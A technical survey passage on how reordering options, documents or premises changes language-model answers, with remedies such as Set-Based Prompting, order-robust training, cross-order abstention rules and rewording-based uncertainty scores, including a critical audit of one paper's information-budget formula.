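Reordering also changes answers to multiple-choice questions, where the options don't form a chain of reasoning. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) attributes this to the combined effect of the model's uncertainty about which of its top choices is right and its preference for options in certain positions, which can vary by question.

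Suppose a model gives the answers 44 and 43 in the Curie question weights of 52 and 48, and that moving an option to first place multiplies its weight by 1.5. Moving 43 to first place raises its weight to 72, so the model's answer changes from 44 to 43. If the weights had been 90 and 10, the same move would raise 43's weight only to 15, and the answer would stay at 44.

Some of the evidence that uncertainty explains order effects comes from comparing models and benchmarks. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*, a summary of the study by the company behind it, reports that the gap between the best and worst accuracy a model could reach through reordering rose with its error rate. As with flip rates, part of that rise is arithmetic. Comparing questions within a model gives more direct evidence. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024) tested six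 orders of the options. Llama 3 70B made the same choice in all six on 90% of questions, and Yi 34B did so on only 49.4%. Reordering had significantly less effect on questions that the models answered correctly, which fits the uncertainty explanation if models are usually more certain when they are right.

The evidence for a position bias is less direct. The researchers deleted all the options except each model's top choices. Accuracy barely changed, so the deleted options were probably not the main cause of the errors. But the remaining options stayed in their original order, so this test did not directly measure the effect of position. The researchers also found that the bias was weaker when the top two choices were next to each other and stronger when they were far apart, which ties the effect more closely to position.

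Answer letters account for some of the instability. Cheng and colleagues found that when LLaVA had to choose a letter, it gave the same answer in every order for 17% of 191 questions about images. This rose to 46% when they compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, and to 61% when they also removed the letters from the prompt. In one example, the model switched to Bugs Bunny when the three wrong options changed places, even though the correct answer, Mickey Mouse, stayed second. A preference for Bugs Bunny's new position could explain the switch, but a preference for the correct answer's position could not.

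#### How judges classified the changed answers

Paruchuri and colleagues tried to classify why models changed their answers in FACET-PROBE, using the answers alone. They took 225 questions on which a model had changed its answer and asked Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the main type of failure from six labels. Gemini Pro, the main judge, labeled 58% of 126 questions from three datasets "content rationalization", meaning that the model's changing answers seem to rest on arguments about the options or the evidence. "Positional anchoring", the label for an answer tied to a position, made up only 18% of labels across all three judges and all 225 questions.

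These figures don't rule out a position bias, because a model can give reasons drawn from the content for an answer that position influenced. The judges also saw short extracts from the answers without the full question, and they often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 with six labels and 0.30 after the labels were merged into three. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the judge. On 49 questions about images, one judge chose content rationalization for 55% and another for 98%.

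### Hallucination when the answer is in the documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents and the model answers from them. *Stable-RAG* tested whether the order of the documents matters even when they are short and one contains the answer. Llama 3 8B received five documents totalling less than 1,000 tokens. The document with the answer stayed in one position while the other four, which can be arranged in 24 ways, were reordered. The table gives the share of 1,000 questions on which reordering led to a hallucination, before and after the training that the paper proposes.

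| Place of the document with the answer | Original model | After Stable-RAG training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50.8% | 28.3% |
| Second | 71.4% | 54.7% |
| Third | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| Fourth | 85.5% | 72.6% |
| Fifth | 84.4% | 73.0% |

Models often give extra weight to the start of a text, which fits the lower rate in the first position. They often do the same with the end of long texts, but here the fifth position was hardly better than the fourth.

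The model answered some questions correctly when the documents were in one order and hallucinated when the same documents were in another. The rates in the table show the worst effect reordering can have, and they probably include questions the model would get wrong in any order, so they don't measure how often reordering turns a correct answer into a hallucination. An ordinary shuffle has a much smaller effect. Shuffling the documents lowered the accuracy of a conventionally fine-tuned version of the same model from 42.1% to 36.4% on the same dataset, though that test used a different search system.

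### When reordering prevents a fallacy

A changed answer can also be an improvement. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Richardson, Kearns and colleagues used a psychological theory of human error to generate 383 problems that should lead people into fallacies. An example of such a fallacy starts from two premises. The first is that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and some other player has a jack. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people thought it did follow.

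According to the theory, people keep the two possibilities in mind and drop the one that doesn't seem to match the new information about Sally. When the premises are reversed, people learn about Sally's king first, before they have any possibilities to drop.

Richardson and colleagues gave the problems to 38 models and then reversed the premises. Between 20% and 88% of each model's fallacies became logically correct answers, including 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4.5. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. These percentages leave out any correct answers that reversal turned into errors, and some fallacies might also have disappeared on a second run of the same prompt. Even so, the result is a reason to count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, which the flip rate combines.

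### Restating the evidence and reasoning for longer

The simplest remedies don't change the model. Paruchuri and colleagues had two Gemini models restate the evidence in a standard form before answering. The table shows the flip rates across six orderings.

| Material | Model | Without restating | With restating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions with passages (MedXpertQA) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 18% |
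| Medical questions with passages (MedXpertQA) | Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 30% |
| Text questions (MMLU-Pro) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 9% |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 7% |
| Mathematics with images (MathVision) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| Mathematics with images (MathVision) | Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 35% |

Only the first row shows a clear improvement, and even that is uncertain. Each test used 50 or 100 questions, and with 50 the margin of error is 12 to 15 percentage points. The same model's flip rate on MedXpertQA was 20% in the audit's comparison with the same-order control, so the starting figure of 30% was unusually high. Restating can help only if the model writes nearly the same restatement whatever the order. With images, the restatement may also leave out details that the question depends on.

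Adding more instructions did not help. When the models also had to reconcile several passes over the medical evidence, the flip rate rose again, from 18% to 29% for Pro and from 30% to 40% for Flash. A short note in the prompt about order raised flip rates by 2 percentage points on average across five models.

Longer reasoning helped on hard questions. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens lowered its flip rate on MedXpertQA from 41% to 28%, while its rate on MMLU-Pro stayed at about 11%. One plausible reason is that a model can copy the facts into its working so that each step comes after the facts it uses.

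In the test with people in a line, with up to 1,024 names, GPT-5.4 got 77.1% of the original prompts right without reasoning and 99.9% with high reasoning effort. On versions with the sentences reworded and reshuffled, its accuracy rose from 82.6% to 99.4%. High effort was less reliable in a separate test with 2,048 names, where the model got 94.0% of the original prompts right but only 65.0% of the altered ones. Since that test changed the wording as well as the order, reordering may account for only part of the gap.

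### Removing order inside the model

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) introduces Set-Based Prompting, which removes information about the order of the answer options from the calculation, so the model's output is the same for every order. The method gives all the options the same starting position, as if each came directly after the question, and changes the attention mask so that no option can attend to another. The text after the options can still attend to all of them, and the order of words within each option is kept.

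The drawbacks of this guarantee are that the model receives input in a form it wasn't trained on, and that its representation of each option can't include comparisons with the others. If a tester treated the Curie facts this way, the model's representation of "She" in one sentence could not include information from "Marie Curie" in another, and the model would have to connect the two when it processed the question.

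Cheng and colleagues applied a similar design to eight test settings that reordered options, images, worked examples, or an image and its question. Averaged over three models, the share of questions with the same answer in every order rose from 73.2% to 97.4%. Average accuracy was 63.3% both before and after, but the share of questions answered correctly in every order rose from 53.3% to 62.5%.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of material. When Qwen2.5-VL compared two book covers, its average accuracy rose from 61.4% to 84.0%. On one dataset where the image and the question were swapped, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 56.5% because the model could no longer use the image when processing the words of the question. Letting it use each when processing the other raised accuracy to 79.9%, and it still gave the same answer in both orders on 99.2% of questions.

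The guarantee also depends on exact arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different total. Under this design, LLaVA gave the same answer in every order on 93% of the 75 test questions with 16-bit numbers and on all of them with 32-bit numbers. Without the design, using 32-bit numbers did not make the answers more consistent.

Further training can reduce the effect of order. Brown and McIlroy (2025) report in *Order Independence With Finetuning* that fine-tuning with Set-Based Prompting improved accuracy and stability on multiple-choice questions. Cheng and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's preferences among the options. Average accuracy across their eight settings rose to 66.2%, and the share of questions answered correctly in every order rose to 65.6%. Unlike a vote over several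 orders, the trained model needs only one run per question.

### Training on several orders

Another approach is to keep the usual design and train the model on many orders. Simply adding shuffled copies to the training data can make answers more stable but less accurate. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on eight shuffled copies of each example. They measured consistency as the share of eight orders that gave the most common answer. For Llama 3.2 3B on questions with retrieved documents, consistency rose from 81.2% to 86.5%, but accuracy fell from 58.8% to 56.3%. On GSM8K, consistency rose by only 2 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 14.4%. Gemma 3 4B also became more consistent and less accurate on both tasks. A tester who measured only flip rates would miss the loss of accuracy and could conclude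 that the model had improved.

Stable-RAG tries to reduce the effect of document order by training on orders that lead to different answers. It runs each question with all 120 orders of five documents and groups the orders by the model's internal representations just before it answers. It then generates one answer per group instead of 120. If some answers are right and others wrong, it trains the model to prefer the most common right answer to the most common wrong one. If every answer is wrong, it trains the model to give the correct answer when the documents contain it and to say "I don't know" when they don't.

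Stable-RAG, which trains a model by comparing document orders, raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy from 45.7% to 52.3% and Qwen3 8B's from 48.1% to 50.3% across three datasets and two search systems. Not all of the gain came from comparing orders. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 44.8% with similar training that did not compare orders, and to 48.1% with Stable-RAG. On another, the similar training did slightly better than Stable-RAG. Reordering still produced a hallucination on 73.0% of questions when the document with the answer came last.

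Chu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, to reduce the effect of order. The model answers each question in several orders, earning 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. If the model is right in every order, all the answers score the same, so training doesn't reinforce them. Chu and colleagues therefore also compare the question's average score with the average for the whole batch of questions. A question then scores above average if the model gets it right in every order and below average if the model gets it wrong in every order, so wrong answers aren't rewarded for being consistent. They report that accuracy and stability improved on questions with retrieved documents, mathematics and text classification.

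## Using disagreement between orders to decide when to answer

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still run it on the same details in several orders and have the system abstain when the answers disagree. The extra runs cost money, and the system will sometimes decline a question that the model would have answered correctly.

### Asking under two orders

The simplest rule is to ask the question with its details in two different orders and answer only if both runs agree. If the Curie prompt produces 44 in one order and 36 in the other, the system abstains or passes the question to a person or a stronger model. If both orders produce 44, the system answers 44. It would also answer 36 if both orders produced 36, because the rule cannot detect an error that occurs in both runs.

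Paruchuri and colleagues compared this rule with majority voting, using FACET-PROBE results for the two Gemini models. The table gives the average accuracy over 26 combinations of model, material and dataset.

| Policy | Runs per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from one run | 1 | 62.9% |
| Abstain if two runs disagree | 2 | 64.8% of the questions answered |
| Majority of three runs | 3 | 64.8% |
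| Majority of six runs | 6 | 64.0% |
| Worst order, picked with the right answers known | 6 | 58.0% |
| Best order, picked with the right answers known | 6 | 67.4% |

The two-run rule declined about a fifth of the questions (it answered 79.7%) and gained 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on the rest. Counting abstentions as wrong, Paruchuri and colleagues put its accuracy over all questions at about 59%, lower than a single run's. (Multiplying the average share of questions answered by the average accuracy on them gives only 52%. Both figures can be right if the model was more accurate on the datasets where it abstained less.) The rule is therefore useful mainly when a person or another system can handle the declined questions.

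On text questions, comparing two runs identified between 47% and 80% of the questions whose answers changed at least once across six orders. Every question that the rule flags is unstable, but the system withholds a correct answer if the first one was right.

Six runs did 0.8 percentage points worse than three, a gap small enough to be chance. Paruchuri and colleagues don't explain the drop, but majority voting helps only on questions that the model usually gets right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each order independently produces the right one with a probability of 70%. The majority is then right 78% of the time with three orders and 84% with six, if a coin toss settles ties. If the probability is only 30%, the majority is right 22% of the time with three orders and 16% with six. More votes make the model's usual answer win more often, whether it is right or wrong, so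 losses on some questions can cancel gains on others.

Even using the correct answers to pick the best order raised accuracy only to 67.4%, so a policy that chooses among orders could not have corrected most of the errors.

A developer can also use the extra runs to sample answers repeatedly with one order. With the same number of runs, voting over repeated samples did 5 to 11 percentage points better than voting over orders on tests with shuffled answer options. On tests with shuffled passages, voting over six orders matched repeated sampling or beat it by up to 9 points. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that the two methods pick up different sources of uncertainty, so combining them might do better than either alone, but would take more computation.

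### Using probabilities instead of answers

Two runs can give the same answer even when the model was almost certain under one order and nearly undecided under the other. In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and colleagues (2025) use the model's probabilities to measure this difference. They limit the method to questions with two possible verdicts, such as whether a set of passages supports or refutes a claim. The Curie question would become the yes-or-no question "Did she turn 44 in the year she won her second Nobel Prize?"

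For each order k, the tester records qₖ, the probability that the model assigns to the outcome of interest, here the correct verdict. Suppose that six orders of the Curie facts give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.60. Their mean, q̄, is 0.85, and their minimum, which the paper writes as q_lo, is 0.60. The spread, measured as the average distance from the mean, is about 0.08. All six runs favour "yes", so a rule based only on the answers would miss the drop to 0.60 under the last order.

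Training penalises a model by −ln p nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Halving that probability adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the penalty. The penalty is also the length of the code needed to store the token using the model's predictions, which is why the paper treats hallucination as a failure of compression. Because training minimises the average penalty over all the orders in which evidence appears, a model can be close to the best possible on average and still do badly under a particular order.

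#### The gain from averaging

Averaging the probabilities over several orders reduces the penalty. Suppose the correct verdict gets a probability of 0.9 under one order and 0.1 under another. The penalties are 0.105 and 2.303 nats, which average 1.204 nats. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.693 nats. The difference of 0.511 nats is the Jensen gap, which is never negative by Jensen's inequality.

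To measure this gain, Chlon and colleagues ran their first experiment on 3,059 questions, each converted to have two possible verdicts. Most came from four existing benchmarks, including FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia evidence supports or refutes a claim, and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The rest were controls with insufficient or outdated evidence. Each question came with 3 to 60 short passages, some of them distractors, presented in 16 orders.

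Averaging across orders lowered the penalty substantially for Qwen2 7B, from 0.371 to 0.267 nats per token, but only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.293 to 0.283. Giving some orders more weight than others improved the result by less than 0.0001 nats, so a plain average was enough.

Jensen's inequality makes the gap positive whenever the probabilities differ, so only the gap's size is informative, although Chlon and colleagues present the positive gaps as support for their theory. One comparison in the paper also looks mislabelled. The paper lists 0.3707 nats as Qwen2's penalty under the best single order, but this is exactly the penalty after averaging plus the average gap (0.2666 + 0.1041), which makes it the penalty of an average order. The Llama figures have the same problem.

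#### How the spread grows with the number of passages

Chlon and colleagues also derive a limit on how fast the spread can grow as the number of passages, n, increases. They work with the logit, ln(q/(1 − q)), which stretches the scale of probabilities near 0 and 1. They assume that moving passage i from position t to position t + 1 changes the logit by at most Cᵢ/t, so moves near the top of the list matter most. Moving the passage through the whole list then changes the logit by at most

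> Cᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

and the sum in brackets grows like ln n. A small change in the logit changes the probability by at most a quarter as much. If C is the total of the Cᵢ over all passages, the average spread can therefore grow no faster than about (C/4) ln n.

The ln n limit on the spread depends on the assumption that the effect of a move shrinks as 1/t. If the effect shrinks faster, the limit levels off, and if it shrinks more slowly, the spread may grow faster than ln n. The result is only an upper limit, so a model whose answers never depend on order would also satisfy it.

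Chlon and colleagues tested the prediction by fitting the line a + b ln n to the measured spread. The table gives the slope b for five models and the implied increase in spread from 3 to 60 passages, which is b ln 20, or about 3b.

| Model | Slope b | Implied increase in spread |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0.377 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.147 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0082 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0047 | 0.014 |
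| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0035 | 0.010 |

The figure for Qwen2 can't be right as stated. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their average distance from the mean can't exceed 0.5. Either the slope is in a different unit or the paper contains an error. For the three larger models, the spread rises by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

A small spread in probability can correspond to a sizeable effect on the logit. Llama 3.3 70B has a slope of 0.244 when the spread is measured in logits, which implies an increase of about 0.73. A logit shift of that size can raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.67, but it would lower one of 0.99 only to 0.98. The order of the passages may therefore affect the larger models' calculations, even though their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 for it to change the verdict.

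The shuffling method also exaggerates the trend. Chlon and colleagues divided each list of passages into six bands and shuffled only within them. With six passages or fewer, every band holds at most one passage, so the order cannot change and the spread from reordering is zero. Longer lists allow more movement, so the spread would grow somewhat regardless of the model's behavior. They checked this with unrestricted shuffles on GPT-4.1 mini, where the logarithmic trend remained but the slope fell from 0.0082 to 0.0049.

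### The information budget

The decision rule rests on a measure of how far one probability is from another. For an event with a probability of a under one distribution and b under another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

> D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

It is zero if a and b are equal and grows as they move apart. Chlon and colleagues use it to define three quantities:

> information budget = average of D(p_ref, qₖ) over the orders
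>
> Bits-to-Trust = D(p*, q_lo)
>
> sufficiency ratio = information budget / Bits-to-Trust

Here p* is the reliability the user wants, such as 0.95 for a hallucination rate of 5%. The reference p_ref is the probability that the outcome holds according to an outside authority, such as a database or a set of labelled answers. Despite its name, Bits-to-Trust is measured in nats. The system answers if the ratio is at least 1 and abstains if it is lower. For stability, the procedure caps each order's contribution to the budget at 6 nats.

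The paper works through an example with a target of 0.95. If the lowest probability across the orders is 0.10, Bits-to-Trust is

> 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) = 2.139 − 0.145 = 1.994 nats.

With a budget of 2.0 nats, the ratio is 2.0/1.994, or just over 1, and the system answers. If the lowest probability is 0.02, Bits-to-Trust rises to 3.519 nats. The same budget then gives a ratio of 0.57, and the system abstains. Using the minimum rather than the mean is meant to make the rule cautious, because a single order with a low probability can raise the requirement.

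The threshold of 1 comes from an inequality that Chlon and colleagues call the Expectation-level Decompression Law. If an outcome has a probability of p under the reference and an average of q̄ across the model's orders, then

> information budget ≥ D(p, q̄).

They read this as the least information needed to raise the probability of the outcome from q̄ to p. If the average q̄ is 0.10, for example, reliability can reach at most 49.5% with a budget of 0.5 nats, 68.9% with 1 nat and 95.1% with 2 nats.

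The inequality gives a necessary condition, but the decision rule uses it as a sufficient one. A reliability of 0.95 requires at least the budget set by the inequality, but a budget that large does not guarantee that the model is reliable. Also, p is the probability under the reference, which may be unrelated to how often the model's own verdict is right.

### Adding evidence and auditing the rule

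In the second experiment, every prompt contained four passages, and the number that contained the answer was chosen at random from zero to three. Keeping the total fixed separates the effect of adding useful evidence from the effect of lengthening the prompt.

Going from zero to three useful passages increased the share of questions that the model attempted by 37.5 percentage points and the accuracy of those attempts by 45.6 points. The estimated budget fell by about 1.1 nats. Chlon and colleagues estimate that each one-nat fall was associated with a drop of 12.7 percentage points in the hallucination rate, or about 14 points in total. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave 11 points per nat.

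The random assignment is good evidence that useful passages reduce hallucination. It is weaker evidence that the budget is a separate cause, because the budget is calculated from the probability of the correct verdict, and a model that gives that verdict a higher probability will make fewer mistakes.

In the third experiment, Chlon and colleagues audited the decision rule. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on the four existing benchmarks and tested it on 528 held-out questions. They fixed the six orders, the cap and the threshold of 1 before scoring. The system abstained on 24.1% of the questions and answered 80.5% of the rest correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate was 0.0% to 0.7%.

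They also counted how often the threshold led to the expected decision to answer or abstain. It did so for 94.7% of questions with three orders, 96.2% with six and 97.1% with twelve. They suggest starting with three orders, which captured most of the gain from averaging, and running six only when the ratio falls below 1 on an important decision.

### What the rule does when the model is wrong

In these experiments, the reference came from the gold label, the benchmark's record of the right answer. The reference is therefore 1 for the correct verdict, and each order adds −ln qₖ to the budget. This is the same penalty as in training, and it is large when the model gives the correct verdict a low probability.

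Suppose the model gives the correct verdict a probability of only 0.02 under every order, so it almost certainly gives the wrong one. The budget is −ln 0.02, or 3.91 nats, and Bits-to-Trust is 3.52. The ratio is 1.11, so the system answers. If the model instead gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.99 under every order, the budget is 0.010 and Bits-to-Trust is 0.041, so the system abstains.

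The table applies the formulas to these and three other cases, all with a reference of 1 and a target of 0.95.

| Probability of the correct verdict | Budget | Bits-to-Trust | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 in all six orders | 3.91 | 3.52 | 1.11 | Answer |
| 0.50 in all six | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.40 | Answer |
| 0.90 in all six | 0.11 | 0.02 | 6.3 | Answer |
| 0.99 in all six | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.24 | Abstain |
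| 0.90 in five, 0.10 in one | 0.47 | 1.99 | 0.24 | Abstain |

When all the orders agree, the system answers at any probability from about 0.0015 to 0.98. It abstains above that range, where the model is most likely to be right, and below it only because of the 6-nat cap. In the last row, a single low probability raises the requirement much more than the budget, so the rule does respond to disagreement and works partly as a test of stability. But it accepts consistent errors and can reject a verdict that is consistent, confident and correct.

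This happens because the budget measures D(p_ref, qₖ), the distance between the reference and the model's prediction. That distance is roughly how much information it would take to correct the model, but the decision rule treats it as information the model already has.

In the paper's second experiment, more useful evidence was associated with a smaller budget and fewer hallucinations, as the formula implies. This result conflicts with a rule that treats a larger budget as a reason to answer. The correlation between useful passages and budget was given as +0.80 in an earlier version of the paper and −0.80 in the later version.

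In an appendix on rare events, the budgets move in the opposite direction, rising from 0.83 nats when the average probability is 0.000 to 2.64 at 0.167 and 2.95 at 1.000. The resulting decisions are sensible, with refusals at the two lowest probabilities and answers at the rest. But the gold-label formula gives a budget of exactly 0 when the probability is 1 in every order, and close to the 6-nat cap when the average is 0.000. Either Chlon and colleagues computed these budgets another way, or the formula in the paper is wrong.

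The published example has a related problem. It combines an average probability of 0.10 with a budget of 2.0 nats. With a reference of 1, the budget must be at least −ln 0.10, or 2.30 nats. The example illustrates the division correctly, but its numbers can't come from the gold-label version used in the experiments.

As published, the rule would not work as a hallucination detector, because calculating the budget requires the right answer in advance, and a wrong answer can still pass.

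### Near-zero hallucination with one wrong answer in five

The audit's hallucination rate seems inconsistent with its accuracy. Abstaining on 24.1% of 528 questions leaves about 401 attempts. If 80.5% of those are correct, about 78 are wrong. Counting every wrong attempt as a hallucination would give a rate of 19.5% of attempts, or about 15% of all questions.

The interval of 0.0% to 0.7% matches the standard Wilson formula for zero cases in 528, so Chlon and colleagues seem to have counted no hallucinations, despite the roughly 78 wrong answers. Both figures can be correct only if "hallucination" in the audit means something narrower than a wrong attempted answer. It might, for instance, cover only answers given when the ratio was below 1, but the rule forbids those, so the count would always be zero.

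The accuracy figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on such a system. About one in five of the answers it gave were wrong. The audit also used gold labels to decide when to abstain, so that accuracy might not hold for questions whose answers nobody has checked.

### Where a reference could come from

Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that in many open-ended settings, no reference answer is available before the model responds. They propose the method for decisions that something other than the model can verify. For example, a rules engine might determine whether an application qualifies for approval, or a database might return the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The check can also happen after the model drafts an answer but before anyone sees it, as when unit tests run on code.

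In most of these cases, the reference makes the ratio unnecessary. If a database holds the correct verdict, the system can return it, and if unit tests can show that code works, the system can release any code that passes. Comparing the model with the reference is still useful for auditing, because it shows how often the model disagrees with a trusted source and whether the disagreement depends on order.

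A tester with no reference might try setting p_ref to the target of 0.95. As long as no order gives a probability above 0.95, the budget is the average distance between the orders' probabilities and the target, and Bits-to-Trust is the largest of those distances. The ratio therefore reaches 1 only if every order gives the same probability. This makes it a very strict test of agreement, but a model that gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.02 in every order would still pass.

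An earlier tool by the paper's lead author needs no gold label because it removes evidence instead of reordering it. The software company deepset built a version for Haystack, its framework for applications that use language models. In deepset's *Calculating a Hallucination Score with the OpenAIChatGenerator*, GPT-4o receives a passage naming the winners of the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics. The tool compares the full prompt with versions that lack the evidence and scores whether the model answers or refuses. The budget was 12 nats for a question about the 2019 prize, above the required 1.89, so the tool approved the answer. The budget was 0 for a question about the 2022 prize, which the passage didn't cover, so the tool's decision was to refuse.

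A budget of this kind at least rises when the evidence makes the model more willing to answer, but the model may still misread the passage and confidently give a wrong answer. In the 2019 example, the tool approved the answer even though it put the upper limit on the risk of hallucination at 54.1%. When GPT-4o answered the same question without the passage, that limit was 0.0%. deepset has since archived the package and did not add the experiment to the main framework.

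Chlon and colleagues do not claim a general solution. Their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen reference and are tightest for binary outcomes. They leave a full test on questions with more options to later work. The summary for general readers of *Predictable Compression Failures*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, likewise limits the aim to checkable decisions and excludes hallucination in open-ended writing.

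## Rewording at random to estimate uncertainty

A question such as "How old did Marie Curie turn in the year she won her second Nobel Prize?" has no details to reorder, but a tester can still reword it. Agreement among the answers to the different wordings can then serve as a measure of confidence. Unlike the information budget, this measure doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance.

### Why reword as well as repeat

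Repeating an unchanged prompt shows how much the answer depends on the random draw of tokens. Rewording the prompt also shows how much the answer depends on the phrasing. Suppose a tester asks the Curie question in five wordings, five times each, and gets 44 for some answers and 36 for others. If every wording produces both ages, repeating any one of them would have revealed the inconsistency. If three wordings always produce 44 and the other two always produce 36, repeating just one would have made the model look certain.

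Researchers often call uncertainty from random generation aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and they use rewording to measure epistemic uncertainty. The division is rough because missing knowledge can also make answers vary between identical runs, as with Kalai's birthday.

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical reason for rewording. They treat the right answer as a function of the input and the model as an approximation to that function. Nobody knows the true function, but a tester can know that certain changes leave its value the same. Any variation in the model's output under those changes must be error. For small random changes of size σ,

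> variance of the model's output / σ² ≈ g² sin² θ,

where g is the steepest rate at which the model's output rises and θ is the angle between that direction and the direction in which the truth rises fastest. Suppose the truth depends only on the first of two coordinates, while the model's output rises by 3 per unit of the first and 4 per unit of the second. Then g² is 25 and sin² θ is 16/25, so the variance is 16σ². All of it comes from the second coordinate, which should have no effect.

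The formula applies to smooth numerical functions, and text is neither smooth nor numerical. It also misses constant errors. If a model's output is exactly 10 too high everywhere, its slope matches the true slope and the variance is zero. Rewording likewise fails to detect errors that a language model repeats under every wording.

### How SPUQ turns rewordings into a score

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind for language models, called "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification".

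The tester first makes k altered versions of the prompt. A language model can write all k paraphrases of the question in one call. The tester can also put filler tokens before or after the question, such as line breaks, an ellipsis or extra question marks. In a chat model, the tester can replace or remove the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. For example, "You are a helpful assistant" can become "You are a friendly assistant". Finally, the tester can change the temperature. These changes work even when the tester can reach the model only through an online interface and so can't add noise inside it.

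The model then answers the original prompt, x₀, and each altered version, x₁ to xₖ. Its answers are y₀ to yₖ. The confidence in y₀ is its weighted average similarity to the other answers:

> confidence = [w₁ s(y₀, y₁) + … + wₖ s(y₀, yₖ)] / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here s is the similarity between two texts. For yes-or-no questions, it is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues got the best results from a measure that counts the words two texts share in the same order. The weight wᵢ is the similarity between xᵢ and x₀, so paraphrases less like the original count for less.

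In one example, GPT-3 had to say whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z will, because he is 17 years older, but the model answered "No" with a probability of 92%, so repeating the question would mostly have produced "No" again. Four paraphrases produced "Yes", "No", "Yes" and "No", each with a probability of at least 83%. Two of the four match the original answer, so with equal weights the confidence is 0.50. If the paraphrases that produced "No" had weights of 0.9 and 0.8, and the others 0.6 and 0.5, the confidence would be 1.7/2.8, or about 0.61.

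Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on four question-answering datasets. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. SPUQ cut this error by about 50% on average compared with other methods. On a summarisation task, GPT-3's error was 0.393 with repeated sampling and 0.214 with SPUQ. The benefit levelled off at about five altered versions.

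Rewording does not explain the whole reduction. Gao and colleagues tuned the temperature along with the type of rewording, and raising the temperature tended to lower the calibration error. Because the models were overconfident, any change that made their answers disagree more would have brought their confidence scores closer to their accuracy. But SPUQ's scores had the strongest correlation with accuracy in most tests, so the method did more than lower every score.

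### SPUQ against repeated sampling and stated confidence

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, June 2026) gives a better idea of how much rewording adds. It tested 24 methods that use only a model's text output on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, all weaker than today's best models, with 500 questions from each dataset. Three datasets required free-text answers: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). Repeated sampling used five answers at temperature 1. SPUQ used the original question and four rewordings, also at a high temperature.

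The comparison also included Inv-Entropy, which Song and colleagues propose. It compares the similarities among the rewordings with the similarities among their answers, and its uncertainty score rises when the two patterns don't match.

The table gives the AUROC of selected methods, averaged over the four models. In "Candidate list", the model lists several possible answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1.

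| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling: semantic entropy | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| Repeated sampling: SelfCheckGPT | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Rewording: SPUQ | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Rewording: Inv-Entropy | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.738 | 0.761 | 0.666 | 0.721 |
| Stated confidence, asked five times | 0.820 | 0.840 | 0.764 | 0.808 |
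| Candidate list, asked once | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.754 | 0.771 |
| Candidate list, asked five times | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.795 | 0.825 |

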